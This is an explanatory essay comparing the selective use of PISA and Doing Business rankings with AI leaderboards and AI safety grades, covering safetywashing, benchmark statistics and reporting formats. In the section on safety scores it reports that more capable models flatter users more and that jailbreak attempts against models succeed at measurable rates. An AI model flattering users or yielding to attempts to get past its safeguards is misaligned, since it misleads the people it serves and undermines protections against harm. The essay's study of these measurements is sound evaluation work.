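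The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ranks models on a Risk Index, the average of six tests. Lower scores are safer. In the May 2026 scores that the Future of Life Institute reprints, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 42.3 and xAI's Grok 4.3 averaged 47.1, so GPT-5.5 ranked as safer overall. But Grok was safer on hazardous questions about virology, where it scored 43.9 and GPT-5.5 scored 84.0. Grok lost that advantage mainly on a test of resistance to attacks on AI agents, where it scored 90.1 and GPT-5.5 scored 41.5. Someone worried about engineered viruses would rank the two models differently from someone running an AI agent on company email.

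The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains that the virology test measures how useful a model is at answering virology questions, so 100 is the worst score. A low score might therefore come from ignorance as well as from refusal. The Future of Life Institute instead describes the score as the rate at which models refuse, which would make 100 the best. Qwen led HELM Safety with 0.98 but scored 99.5 on virology. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.96 on HELM Safety and 42.3 on virology.

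Missing components can change these averages too. Qwen has no result for attacks on agents, so its Risk Index average of 56.3 covers five tests instead of six. That puts it just ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 57.7, but any score above 64.5 on the missing test would have put it behind. Gemini's own HELM Safety average of 0.87 leaves out a score of 0.00 on a test of social bias, and would be 0.70 with the zero included. The zero may be due to a technical fault, because the test requires an exact match with the expected answer and a model that always used the wrong format would score zero. The institute's table includes no explanation of the omission.

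The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security flaws, gives separate results for the gravest risks. One of its measures is the chance that a single attempt to get round a model's safeguards will produce help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. The difference is real, but neither rate is low enough to stop a patient attacker. However, developers can watch for repeated attempts and block the account, and a per-attempt rate doesn't reflect that.

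### Safety scores that follow capability

Some safety scores rise simply because models get more capable. In 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety and several universities measured how often this happened. They called the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing."

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models. This sum captured 70.8% of the variation between models and served as each model's capability score. They then compared how the models ranked on capability and on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

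| Benchmark (higher scores are safer) | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
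| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues reasoned that a safety benchmark with a similarly high correlation with capability, such as ETHICS or TruthfulQA, measures little beyond capability. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. On others, more capable models were less safe because they flattered users more and had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

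A benchmark's scoring method can be enough to cause the problem. A well-calibrated model is right 60% of the time when it assigns 60% confidence to its answers. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds calibration error to a second term that depends on accuracy. A model that is always right but assigns only 80% confidence to its answers has a calibration error of (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and a second term of zero, so it scores 0.04. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer has no calibration error, but its second term is 0.6 × 0.4, so it scores 0.24. The second model gets a much worse score despite its perfect calibration. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with Brier scores, but only 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

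An improvement can still be useful when the correlation is high, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people, whatever the reason. The objection is to a company that takes credit for special work on safety when a larger model would have had the same effect. The sample was also small. With only 26 models, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.39 to be statistically significant, so the figures for Discrim-Eval and human-written jailbreaks are compatible with no relationship. As on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the models also ranged widely in size, which tends to raise correlations.

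Later work suggests that safety scores don't all measure the same thing. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of up to 192 models to individual questions in eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refused, how truthful they were, and how they handled requests that are harmful only in context. Five of the eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests, so a plain average would mostly reward strictness. These findings concern how safety tests relate to one another, not how they relate to capability.

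The newer evidence on capability and safety is more anecdotal. In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety ranked Gemini 3 Pro first for capability but ninth for safety on its Risk Index, and Claude Opus 4.5 second for capability and first for safety. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. Both results fit the 2024 finding that more capable models aren't safer in every way. The Risk Index result may partly reflect the index's design, because it includes the kinds of test on which scores had not risen with capability in 2024.

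### How people cite the grades

News reports on the AI Safety Index have mostly led with bad results rather than the winner. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) put Anthropic's first place and its C+ in one sentence, and reported that the leading companies had weakened their promises to pause development. The headline of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* also reported that no company had earned more than a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

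A grade for one category can mislead readers, just as an overall grade can. In December 2025, the headline of *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as having some of the worst possible grades for existential safety. *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) reported just below its headline that none of the companies had a robust strategy for controlling superintelligent systems. A reader of Kulp's headline might have assumed that the other companies were prepared.

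The word "safest" is easier to misread, because it can mean either "safer than the others" or "very safe". Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, began by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts. The experts had graded only nine companies and given Anthropic a C+. But Krishan used the phrase for contrast and immediately described the panel's criticism of Anthropic's military work, so readers were unlikely to be reassured. The Center for AI Safety also called Claude Opus 4.5 "the safest frontier model", based on six tests, but the same newsletter mentioned that the model was somewhat vulnerable to attempts to bypass its safeguards.

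The clearest case of selective use involves a benchmark score rather than a grade. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions whose answers are stated in the text. Its makers included these to check ordinary comprehension, and Ren and colleagues found that scores on them correlated with capability at 0.77. They say Google DeepMind nevertheless reported its models' higher scores on these questions as a safety result. Anyone who read the makers' description of the test would have had reason to reject that claim.

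Examples of companies or officials quoting a safety grade without its components are hard to find. One likely reason is that companies have little to gain from advertising a C+. They would have more reason to advertise a "Very Good", but a company that used that grade to claim that its chatbot resists attackers would be omitting relevant results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that every model tested, including several leading ones with good AILuminate grades in normal use, did worse under deliberate attack. Customers couldn't look up how much worse a particular model did, because MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives the results without naming the systems.

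### Do grades change what companies do?

Publishers of safety rankings argue that outsiders have little to compare without them. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and testers had used only 12 on the leading models by March 2024. Buyers couldn't compare one company's results with another's because each developer chose its own small set, a choice that a common test removes. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* adds that organisations can use the grades directly in their decisions. That is true for choosing between systems but, given MLCommons' own caveats, less so for deciding whether any of them is safe enough.

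Grading AI companies on safety has led them to disclose some new information. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. Five did so again in 2026. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their whistleblowing policies, but Google DeepMind and Meta gave details of theirs through the survey or other documents.

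There is no good evidence that any company changed its practices because of its grade. Meta published a fuller safety framework and its grade rose, but the institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The 2026 panel cared most about companies' promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped theirs.

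Companies can also respond to a ranking by withdrawing from it. xAI answered the institute's earlier surveys but not the one in 2026. MLCommons lists models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that qualified for its French test but have no grade, because their makers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results.

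## Does the warning from PISA apply to AI leaderboards?

The case for worrying about AI leaderboards because of PISA is an argument by analogy:

1. People use PISA's rankings selectively.
2. As a result, governments have made worse decisions.
3. AI leaderboards share the features responsible.
4. AI leaderboards are therefore likely to cause similar harm.

Gove's use of the 2000 results is one of several cases that support the first step. The claim about worse decisions needs separate evidence, because a misleading speech can harm education only if someone acts on it. The conclusion also requires that people use AI rankings for similar decisions, since a resemblance between the two kinds of table isn't enough.

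### Looking for harm

To show that selective use did harm, a critic would have to find a decision based on it, then show that the omitted finding would have changed the decision and that the alternative would have worked better. The research on Sweden and Australia documents how politicians read PISA, but little beyond that. Swedish conservatives, for example, had wanted early grades for three decades, so they would probably have kept asking for them whatever PISA found.

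Critics often allege broader damage. In 2014 a group of academics wrote an open letter to the OECD blaming PISA's three-year cycle for short-term fixes aimed at climbing the ranking. According to the UOC UNESCO Chair's *Academics call to stop PISA testing as it damages education worldwide*, they also complained that PISA ignored physical, moral, civic and artistic development. Education International's *Looking at PISA from an Education Union Perspective* (2023), which presents the teachers' unions' case, adds narrower curricula, less freedom for teachers and uncritical copying of other countries' policies, but gives no measurements of them. A narrower curriculum would be hard to detect in PISA scores, because PISA doesn't test the subjects schools would be neglecting. The unions still accept PISA as one diagnostic tool among several.

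The closest thing to a documented case comes from Spain, where the misleading figure was a measure of equity, not the ranking. Montse Gomendio became Spain's secretary of state for education in 2012 and was later the OECD's deputy director for education. In *PISA: Mission Failure*, Gomendio (2023) recounts that the OECD had praised Spanish schools as equitable since the first PISA cycle because pupils' scores varied mostly within schools rather than between them.

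That measure works badly in a country that makes many pupils repeat a year. PISA tests by age, so a Spanish school's sample could include 15-year-olds who were several grades apart. Suppose differences between schools contribute 2,000 to the variance of pupils' scores and differences within schools contribute 6,000. Schools then account for 25% of the total. If pupils who have repeated years raise the variance within schools to 8,000, schools account for only 20%. The system looks more equal, although the differences between schools are as large as before.

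According to Gomendio, Spanish politicians used the praise for equity to play down the country's poor overall scores. Meanwhile, nearly a third of Spanish pupils were dropping out early, most of them disadvantaged or migrants. So someone who looks past the headline can still pick a misleading detail. Gomendio doesn't show that Spain would have reformed its schools sooner without the praise, and as a former minister who met resistance in office, she has some motive to believe it.

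### Germany's PISA shock

Germany is the best counterexample. The first PISA results put it below the OECD average in reading, mathematics and science, which contradicted what the public believed about German schools. According to the OECD's *Germany's PISA Shock*, the results also showed that pupils' scores depended heavily on family background, and the media debated the results for months.

Niemann (2015) argues that PISA made reform possible after decades of stalemate. The attention let the OECD discredit some existing practices, and German politicians cited successful countries when they demanded change. PISA served to legitimise change, as it did in Sweden, but this may have done some good. Davoli and Entorf, in *The PISA Shock, Socioeconomic Inequality, and School Reforms in Germany*, credit the reforms with a significant improvement in results and a smaller gap between advantaged and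 disadvantaged children. IZA's *School Reforms and Socioeconomic Inequality in Germany* describes a school system that became more standardised, centralised and closely monitored.

The German response was not particularly selective. The government reacted to the large gaps between social groups as well as to the low average, so in this case, at least, a bad headline result drew attention to the more detailed findings.

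By 2022 Germany's reading score had fallen back to roughly its 2000 level, and by 2025 it had fallen another 15 points. The OECD's country note on Germany describes the 2025 results as the lowest PISA has measured there in all three subjects.

| Germany in PISA 2025 | Science | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (change since 2022) | 486 (−7) | 465 (−15) | 464 (−11) |
| Rank (places lost since 2022) | 23rd (1) | 24th (2) | 26th (1) |
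| Pupils below Level 2 | 27% | 32% | 34% |
| Rise in that share since 2015, in percentage points | 10 | 15 | 17 |

The social gap has also widened again. Advantaged German pupils scored 125 points more in science than disadvantaged ones, compared with an OECD average gap of 85. Since 2015, disadvantaged pupils' scores have fallen while advantaged pupils' scores have held steady. Germany's ranks have slipped by only a place or two since 2022, so someone who saw only the ranks would have little reason to suspect a second PISA shock.

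It is hard to say what the reforms achieved, because we can't see how Germany would have scored without them. Pupils tested in 2003 had spent most of their school years in the old system, so the reforms can hardly explain any improvement that early. Pupils tested in 2025 started school in about 2016 and had known only the reformed system, yet they did worst. The reforms may still have helped, since scores fell across the OECD and other pressures may have outweighed any benefit.

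No one knows what those other pressures were, either. Schleicher, in *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*, writes that the data don't explain why scores are falling. Many countries' scores were falling before the pandemic, and the OECD found no simple link between the length of school closures and later trends in reading. Hatch and Banerjee (2026), in *Highs in the East, Lows in the West, and Concerns All Around*, also question the popular explanation that phones and screens are to blame. Wales and Scotland did worse than England although their phone use was not very different, and Iceland had the largest ten-year fall in reading and science although its pupils mostly report less digital distraction than average.

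The OECD replied to the 2014 open letter by pointing to improvement in Germany and Poland. In *Katie Zahedi Explains Why Many Educators Reject PISA* (Ravitch, 2014), Zahedi objected that this equated progress with higher PISA scores, as the letter had complained. The objection is fair, but Germany now has a check on PISA in its own monitoring study, the IQB-Bildungstrend. The IQB, which runs the study, announced that PISA's 2025 results were in line with it. The recent decline is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of PISA's questions, though this doesn't settle whether the earlier gains were real.

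### Comparison and political cost

Schleicher defends the OECD's comparisons on grounds that don't depend on Germany. He argues that PISA gives countries with very different schools an agreed yardstick. Pupils don't revise for it and their grades don't depend on it, which limits cramming. He adds that disappointing results often lead to intense national debate and substantial policy changes.

Some findings are also meaningless without other countries to compare. Schleicher's booklet estimates how much 15-year-olds gain from a year of schooling. In England it is 24 to 27 points, depending on the subject, and in the United States 12 to 14. An American official who saw only the American figure could not tell that it was low. The estimates also refine the rule of thumb that 20 points equal a year. The United Kingdom's 9-point lead over the United States in science is worth about four months of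 schooling at the English rate and eight at the American one. (The American estimate lacks the adjustments for family background that the others have, and none of them should be extended beyond about age 15.)

Gomendio accepts that PISA succeeds in comparing education systems but thinks it has failed at its main task, because average results in OECD countries did not improve between 2000 and 2018. In its report on the 2018 results, the OECD wrote that PISA had helped policymakers "lower the cost of political action" and had made inaction politically harder. Gomendio reads this as blaming governments for ignoring good advice, and disputes both that the advice was good and that evidence makes reform politically easier.

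Class size is Gomendio's main example. Smaller classes are expensive and, according to some of PISA's most robust evidence, don't improve results across a whole school system. The OECD advised larger classes, yet many countries kept making classes smaller. Gomendio thinks teachers' unions want smaller classes because hiring more teachers gives the unions more members and more power. A union that stands to lose from a reform opposes it for that reason, so more evidence won't change its mind.

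Education International argues for smaller classes as one of the conditions that let teachers and pupils do well. It also cites earlier PISA cycles to support its general view of what makes education systems strong, but doesn't mention the OECD's finding on class size.

Gomendio's own evidence has gaps. Flat scores don't prove that PISA had no effect, because scores might have fallen without it. The argument about unions relies on a contrast between East Asia, which has weak unions and excellent results, and Latin America, which has strong unions and poor results. Those regions differ in many other ways, and Gomendio criticises the OECD for drawing lessons from this kind of contrast. Germany is also an awkward case for Gomendio, because PISA seems to have helped end a long stalemate there.

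If Gomendio is broadly right, though, selective use of PISA does less harm than its critics fear. Where a powerful group would have blocked a reform anyway, a minister who quoted every caveat and subgroup result would have ended up with the same policy. Selective use matters most where a government is free to act and the headline prompts it to do so.

### Ranks that move governments

The World Bank's Doing Business report provides better evidence on whether headlines prompt governments to act. It scored countries on how quickly and cheaply a firm could, for example, register or get a building permit, and from 2006 it ranked them all. The Bank's staff wrote in 2005 that a single rank put pressure on governments because politicians and journalists easily understood it.

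Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, looked at 51 English-language news stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed the index. Officials from half of these countries had publicly promised to reach a particular rank, much as Australia did with PISA. By 2015, more than 50 countries had committees that used the index to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with these committees made an average of 2.7 relevant reforms a year and rose 11 places, while the others made 1.2 and fell 13. Countries with committees also gained about twice as many places per reform, which suggests that they chose reforms with the ranking in mind. However, governments that were already keen on reform may have been more likely to set up committees, so the difference can't all be credited to the committees.

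Doshi and colleagues tested whether reform sped up in 2006, when the full ranking began, to separate the ranking's effect from that of the data behind it. They used four measures of how hard it was to start a business. All four improved faster after 2006, but only two still showed a break after adjusting for the existing trend. The cost of starting a business fell by an extra 5% and the number of procedures by an extra 2%. In their model, these effects would build up over time to about 15% and 9%. This is weak evidence, because the z values are about 1.8 and 1.9, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. However, the Bank had introduced its scores and lists gradually, which would make any break harder to detect.

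An experiment gives clearer results. Doshi and colleagues described an unnamed emerging economy to 150 American investment professionals, giving all of them the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income. Some also learned that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, some that it ranked 130th, and the rest saw no rank. The investors then rated how likely they were to recommend investing there, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who saw the rank of 30 gave ratings 1.1 points higher than those who saw 130. Seeing no rank was almost as good as seeing 30, so the bad rank did most of the work. (The difference between no rank and 130 shrinks from 1.0 to 0.6 points, and is no longer significant at the 95% level, after adjustments for the investors' jobs and experience.)

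The experiment can't show how much a country's rank matters to investors who have detailed information about that country. But governments thought it mattered. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, promised to take the country from around 130th to 50th and later to 30th. Officials drew up 46 proposals that closely followed the index's components, and the government cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. It also began ranking India's states. India later rose 30 places in one year.

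Indian officials had therefore read the subscores carefully, as a list of things to change. The danger in this case was that they would improve what the index measured and little else. Doshi and colleagues take no position on whether the reforms were good. They cite a study that compared the index with surveys of firms and found large differences between the formal rules and actual practice. Some firms in countries ranked low for construction permits got their permits faster than firms in countries ranked higher.

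The World Bank discontinued its Doing Business report in 2021, after staff had raised concerns about irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions (World Bank, 2021). Gold (2021) reports that an independent investigation found that the Bank's former chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had applied pressure to have China ranked more favourably. Georgieva disputed the finding.

Doing Business gives good reason to think that ranks change what governments do. It is plausible that leaving out published findings has also led to worse policy, but nobody has shown this, and neither Doing Business nor PISA provides much evidence for it.

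### Choosing a model and explaining a score

AI leaderboards share several features with PISA and Doing Business. They reduce many results to one number, the leading scores are often close, and at least one government has made a rank a national goal. Averages also cause similar confusion. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) blames averages for contradictory headlines about whether AI has overtaken people. It uses test questions, some from PISA, to measure human and AI performance on a separate scale for each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. Relative to people, current models did better on the knowledge scales than on the others.

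The most important difference between PISA rankings and AI leaderboards is what people use them to find out. A minister who looks at Finland's PISA score wants to know why Finland does well, and the score can't explain that. Most of the bad arguments from PISA, such as the one for early grades in Sweden, treat the score as if it could. A company that looks at a leaderboard usually wants to know only which model to use. It doesn't have to copy the model's training, so it can benefit from the best model without understanding why it is the best. A rank is far better evidence for that choice than for an explanation, if the test resembles the company's work.

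A company can also check a ranking by giving two models 50 of its own tasks in an afternoon, whereas a country can't try out Finnish schools for a month. Suppose the first model completes 40 tasks and the second 30, with 14 that only the first completes and 4 that only the second does. By the paired test used earlier for benchmarks, z is 10/√18, or about 2.4, so the difference is statistically significant even in this small trial. Detecting a gap of 2 percentage points would take nearly 1,000 tasks if the models' results differed on a tenth of them, but a gap that small seldom matters to a buyer.

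PISA's results stand for three years or more, while the operators of an AI leaderboard can correct a mistake or replace an outdated test within weeks. Quick changes limit the harm to people who check the leaderboard again. But they also mean that an official who quotes a model's position from last month may be wrong through no fault of the leaderboard, and a later correction doesn't reverse decisions already based on the old ranking.

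Competition between leaderboards helps less than it might. A careful reader can compare several, but a company can quote whichever one makes it look best. People also may not consult the rival rankings. When Doshi and colleagues compared media mentions of Doing Business and seven similar indexes between 2010 and 2017, Doing Business had 65% of the total.

Other differences make AI rankings less trustworthy than PISA. Some companies could test several models privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. A government can choose whether to take part in PISA, but it can't do the same with groups of pupils. AI companies also earn money from a high rank, while pupils gain nothing from their country's rank. But that money also gives rivals a motive to expose unfair methods, as researchers at Cohere helped to do on Chatbot Arena.

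Developers can also train towards a test much more easily than schools can. If PISA scores barely moved in two decades of governments trying to raise them, preparing a whole country's students for the test must be difficult. A developer can retrain a model in weeks, and the experiment with Chatbot Arena's data shows how much that can raise a score. Keeping the questions private makes this harder, but it also stops outsiders from checking the test.

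These last problems affect the score itself. Someone who reads every subscore and footnote will still be misled if the company entered only its luckiest version or trained the model on similar questions. In that respect, AI leaderboards deserve more suspicion than PISA, but for reasons other than selective use.

### Which decisions are at risk

The warning from PISA applies least to a company buying a model. The buyer can run a trial, ask colleagues and switch to another model if the first disappoints. A wrong choice might waste a few weeks and some money. The risk grows if the buyer signs a long contract or builds a product around one model's particular behavior. A trial can also easily miss rare failures. After 50 tasks without a serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 6%.

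The warning applies much more strongly to a government funding a national AI programme. A minister who has spent public money for several years will want to know whether the programme worked, and that is a question about causes, as with PISA. It is hard to answer because the country's rank also depends on other countries' models, the results take years to arrive, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the programme. Politicians will also want to claim credit. The most likely mistake is to work through an index's components, as Doing Business encouraged officials to do. For South Korea, that would mean paying for better performance on mainly English, text-based tasks when its citizens mostly need a model that works well in Korean.

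That hasn't clearly happened, since the Intelligence Index was only one part of the South Korean ministry's evaluation. A poor rank might also end complacency in some countries and persuade their governments to pay for their own testing, as PISA did in Germany. A national evaluation agency would be useful even if the country never reached its target.

The warning has moderate force for lawmakers. They often ask how far ahead one country's developers are, because strict rules look harder to justify when a rival is close behind. Composite indexes don't provide a stable measure of that lead, and a law based on the gap in one version of an index would outlast that version by years. But legislation is slow, and its opponents look for weak evidence. The relevant question for a safety rule is also usually what a model can do, which ranks don't measure. When Britain's National Cyber Security Centre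 warned organisations about AI-enabled attacks in December 2026, it relied on a detailed test of what two models had done.

Mistakes could do the most damage when buyers use a leaderboard to judge whether a model is safe. Their usual protections don't work in this case. A short trial will almost never reveal a failure that happens once in 10,000 requests, and a correction to the ranking may come only after someone has been hurt. Much of the evidence also comes from companies selling the model. The closest parallel in PISA is Spain's reputation for equity. A reassuring result on one measure made it easier to ignore the pupils who were leaving school.

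Misleading uses of safety rankings are still rare in the published examples, but that may change if companies earn grades good enough to advertise. A hospital choosing a chatbot might then take an A as proof that the chatbot is safe for patients.

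## Reporting formats that reduce selective reading

A letter grade omits any conditions on the result, which is one reason a hospital might read too much into an A. Statisticians, education ministers and AI testers have all proposed ways to publish more detail alongside the headline result. Most of these proposals supply only one kind of missing finding.

### Singer and Braun's five recommendations

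*Testing international education assessments* (Singer and Braun, 2018) argues that chasing ranks misleads governments and distracts them from better uses of the data. It makes five recommendations for PISA and similar tests.

| Recommendation | What it would add to a ranking |
|---|---|
| Publish results in ways that give less weight to rank | How certain the order is and how widely scores vary |
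| Link the results to census and school records | Better measures of pupils' backgrounds |
| Move the tests to computers | More precise scores, and records of pupils' effort |
| Follow the same pupils over time | How much pupils learn, not just what they know at 15 |
| Use the results to choose policies for randomised trials | Whether a policy causes better results |

Only the first is about presentation. Singer and Braun expect the fifth to improve policy the most, because test results can at best suggest which policies deserve a trial. Sweden, for example, could have introduced early grading in randomly chosen schools and compared their pupils with those in other schools. Sparks (2018) reports in *Three Better Ways to Use Global Tests* that Schleicher agrees PISA can suggest hypotheses but not establish causes.

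Singer and Braun offer two national reports on PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, as models for the first recommendation. The United States ranked 13th. Its statistics agency colour-coded the other countries in three groups: seven with significantly higher averages, eight with no significant difference and six with significantly lower averages. The American range was 8th to 16th by the counting method. Canada's statistics agency gave each average a 95% confidence interval (roughly two standard errors either side), showed how widely scores varied within each country, and added results for the ten provinces. Singer and Braun like these formats because readers can use their own country as a reference point, but they cite no test of whether readers understood the formats better than a ranking.

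Confidence intervals can mislead too because, as with arena scores, overlapping intervals don't prove a tie. Singer and Braun note that Canada came tenth in mathematics in PISA 2015, with an interval that overlapped those of Korea, in seventh place, and Germany, in 16th. A reader might take this to mean that Canada and Germany were level. The American colours avoid this problem because the agency has already made the comparison.

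Neither format would have corrected the Japanese newspaper coverage that Sparks describes. The newspapers celebrated Japan's rise from fourth to second in science between 2012 and 2015, although its score had dropped from 547 to 538. The 9-point drop may be noise, but it is not evidence of improvement. Readers needed the earlier score, which a chart of a single year's results leaves out.

### The ministers' complaint

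At a 2019 conference in Dubai, education ministers asked the OECD to communicate PISA's findings better. Stewart reports in *Pisa's 'rich' resource risked by 'useless' rankings* that João Costa, Portugal's secretary of state for education, called the ranking "the most useless part of Pisa". Portugal had been rising, so Costa was not complaining about a bad result.

Costa partly blamed the OECD's timetable. When the previous results came out, everyone discussed reading, mathematics and science, but the results for collaborative problem solving followed some months later, when politicians had stopped paying attention. Singer and Braun describe a similar delay with independent studies of the data, some of which appear after the next cycle's rankings. Leonor Briones, the education secretary of the Philippines, added that governments must also be ready to explain the results, because the public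 can analyse them too.

Schleicher sympathised, but said it was very hard to convey PISA's complexity to the public. The OECD has since dealt with part of the complaint. In September 2026 it published scores for computational problem solving on the same day as the three main subjects, leaving only the full analysis for later. The OECD (2026) press release opens with the decline in average scores rather than the leading countries. It then reports the share of pupils who are low performers in all three subjects, which has risen from 16% to one in five since 2022.

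But the OECD also printed ranks in its summary booklet and named a "top-10" in its executive summary. It may feel it has little choice. Schools Week's *The global education race*, a review of a book on international testing, says the book argues that the OECD accepts the media's demand for league tables because it needs the attention.

### Lithuania's rank ranges

A country can report its rank as a range instead of a single position without waiting for the OECD. *EBPO PISA 2025* (Dukynaitė and Jakubauskė, 2026), Lithuania's official presentation of its 2025 results, places the country "20th to 29th" of 91 in science because 19 systems scored significantly higher, nine did not differ significantly and 62 scored lower. The OECD's science table lists the same nine systems as not significantly different from Lithuania.

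| Lithuania, 2025 | Score | Position by score | Official range | Range by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 488 | 22nd | 20th–29th | 20th–29th |
| Reading | 464 | 25th | 19th–27th | 19th–27th |
| Mathematics | 470 | 21st | 20th–27th | 20th–26th |
| Computational problem solving | 512 | 16th | 14th–23rd | 14th–22nd |

The official range is one place too wide in the last two rows, apparently because it runs from the highest-placed tied country to the lowest. In mathematics, Lithuania is tied with the United States, in 27th place, but the list of ties leaves out Sweden, which is slightly higher in the table. This small mistake shows that publishers need to explain how they calculate a range.

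A rank range shows that the order is not exact, but it does not show whether Lithuania improved. The presentation reports separately that Lithuania's science score rose by 3 points and its reading score fell by 8. A rank range also makes every position in it look equally likely. In science, Lithuania's average puts it 22nd, near the top of its range, so a reader who assumed the middle would rank it two or three places too low.

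The OECD also publishes ranges of ranks, but in an annex, as The Northern Voices, a news site on the Nordic and Baltic countries, points out. Most people see only single positions. For example, the Turkish news site Bianet reported that Türkiye came 19th in science, up 15 places. The OECD's table shows seven systems level with Türkiye, so its range is 14th to 21st. Leaving out the range hardly matters here, because Türkiye's score rose by 18 points and even 21st would be a large improvement on 34th.

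A third format replaces ranks with counts. On TIMSS, a rival test to PISA, others had reported that the United States tied for 13th place in fourth-grade mathematics. Education Next's *What International Test Scores Reveal About American Education* instead reports ten systems above the United States, nine level with it and 34 below. The counts take only slightly more space than the rank and include the ties.

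### Separate results for groups and regions

Ranges and counts show uncertainty but not differences between pupils. A policy brief from the National Education Policy Center recommends that PISA and TIMSS report every result, and every change over time, separately for pupils with different family resources, such as the number of books at home or the mother's education. Readers could then see whether a country scores low because its pupils do worse than similar pupils elsewhere or because more of them are disadvantaged. PISA already publishes some of these breakdowns, but the headline average does not show them.

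Such results can change a conclusion about schools. Singer and Braun cite Jerrim's finding, from Australian PISA 2012 data, that second-generation immigrants from East Asia scored about as well as pupils in East Asia, although they had attended Australian schools. Families who emigrate are not typical of those who stay, but the result suggests that East Asia's lead is not entirely due to its schools. A government that imports East Asian textbooks may therefore gain less than it expects.

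Regional results are more contentious. Massachusetts took part in PISA 2015 separately, and its reading average was statistically level with those of the best East Asian systems. Singer and Braun consider national averages almost meaningless for countries with decentralised schools, but William Schmidt, an education researcher at Michigan State University, told Sparks that a comparison about the United States needs to cover the whole country. The Massachusetts result is useful to state officials, but a federal official who quoted it as evidence about American schools in general would be using it selectively.

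### Margins, spreads and official guidance

The most common proposal for AI tests is to publish confidence intervals. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends them for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On other sets of similar questions, it might score anything from 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better. Comparing the models question by question would not show that the rival is better, even if it got the same 83 questions right plus four more. When exactly one of two equally good models is right on each of four questions, the same model gets all four right one time in eight.

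A confidence interval around an average lead doesn't show where the lead holds. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the spread across systems beside the average. Suppose one method leads another by 15 points on one system and 6 on a second, but trails by 3 on a third. Its average lead is 6 points and the spread is 9, so a buyer has reason to check the results for their own kind of system.

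Hu and colleagues tested their proposal by running the methods themselves and by examining tables already published in benchmark papers. Of 31 leads larger than their spread, 27 held for every type of fault or scenario, compared with two of 39 smaller leads. The spread is therefore informative, but they did not test whether readers would use it.

Hu and colleagues also want researchers to publish the result for each test case, which can expose errors that a summary hides. On 49 cases, a duplicated column heading caused one method to fail without warning and return the columns in their original order as its answer. These failures produced a statistically significant reversal between two methods, which disappeared when Hu and colleagues removed the duplicate. They could examine the published files for 21 research papers, and none included enough to recheck all the main comparisons without rerunning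 the methods.

Official guidance now covers some of these points. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, introduced in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, mainly for technical staff who test AI systems. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft asks them to publish confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers.

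NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* adds that common ways of reporting results can confuse different kinds of performance, such as a model's accuracy on a particular set of questions and its accuracy on similar questions in general. NIST researchers tested a method on 22 models and three benchmarks to estimate this general accuracy, and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing approaches. NIST also lists how to rank models validly as an open question.

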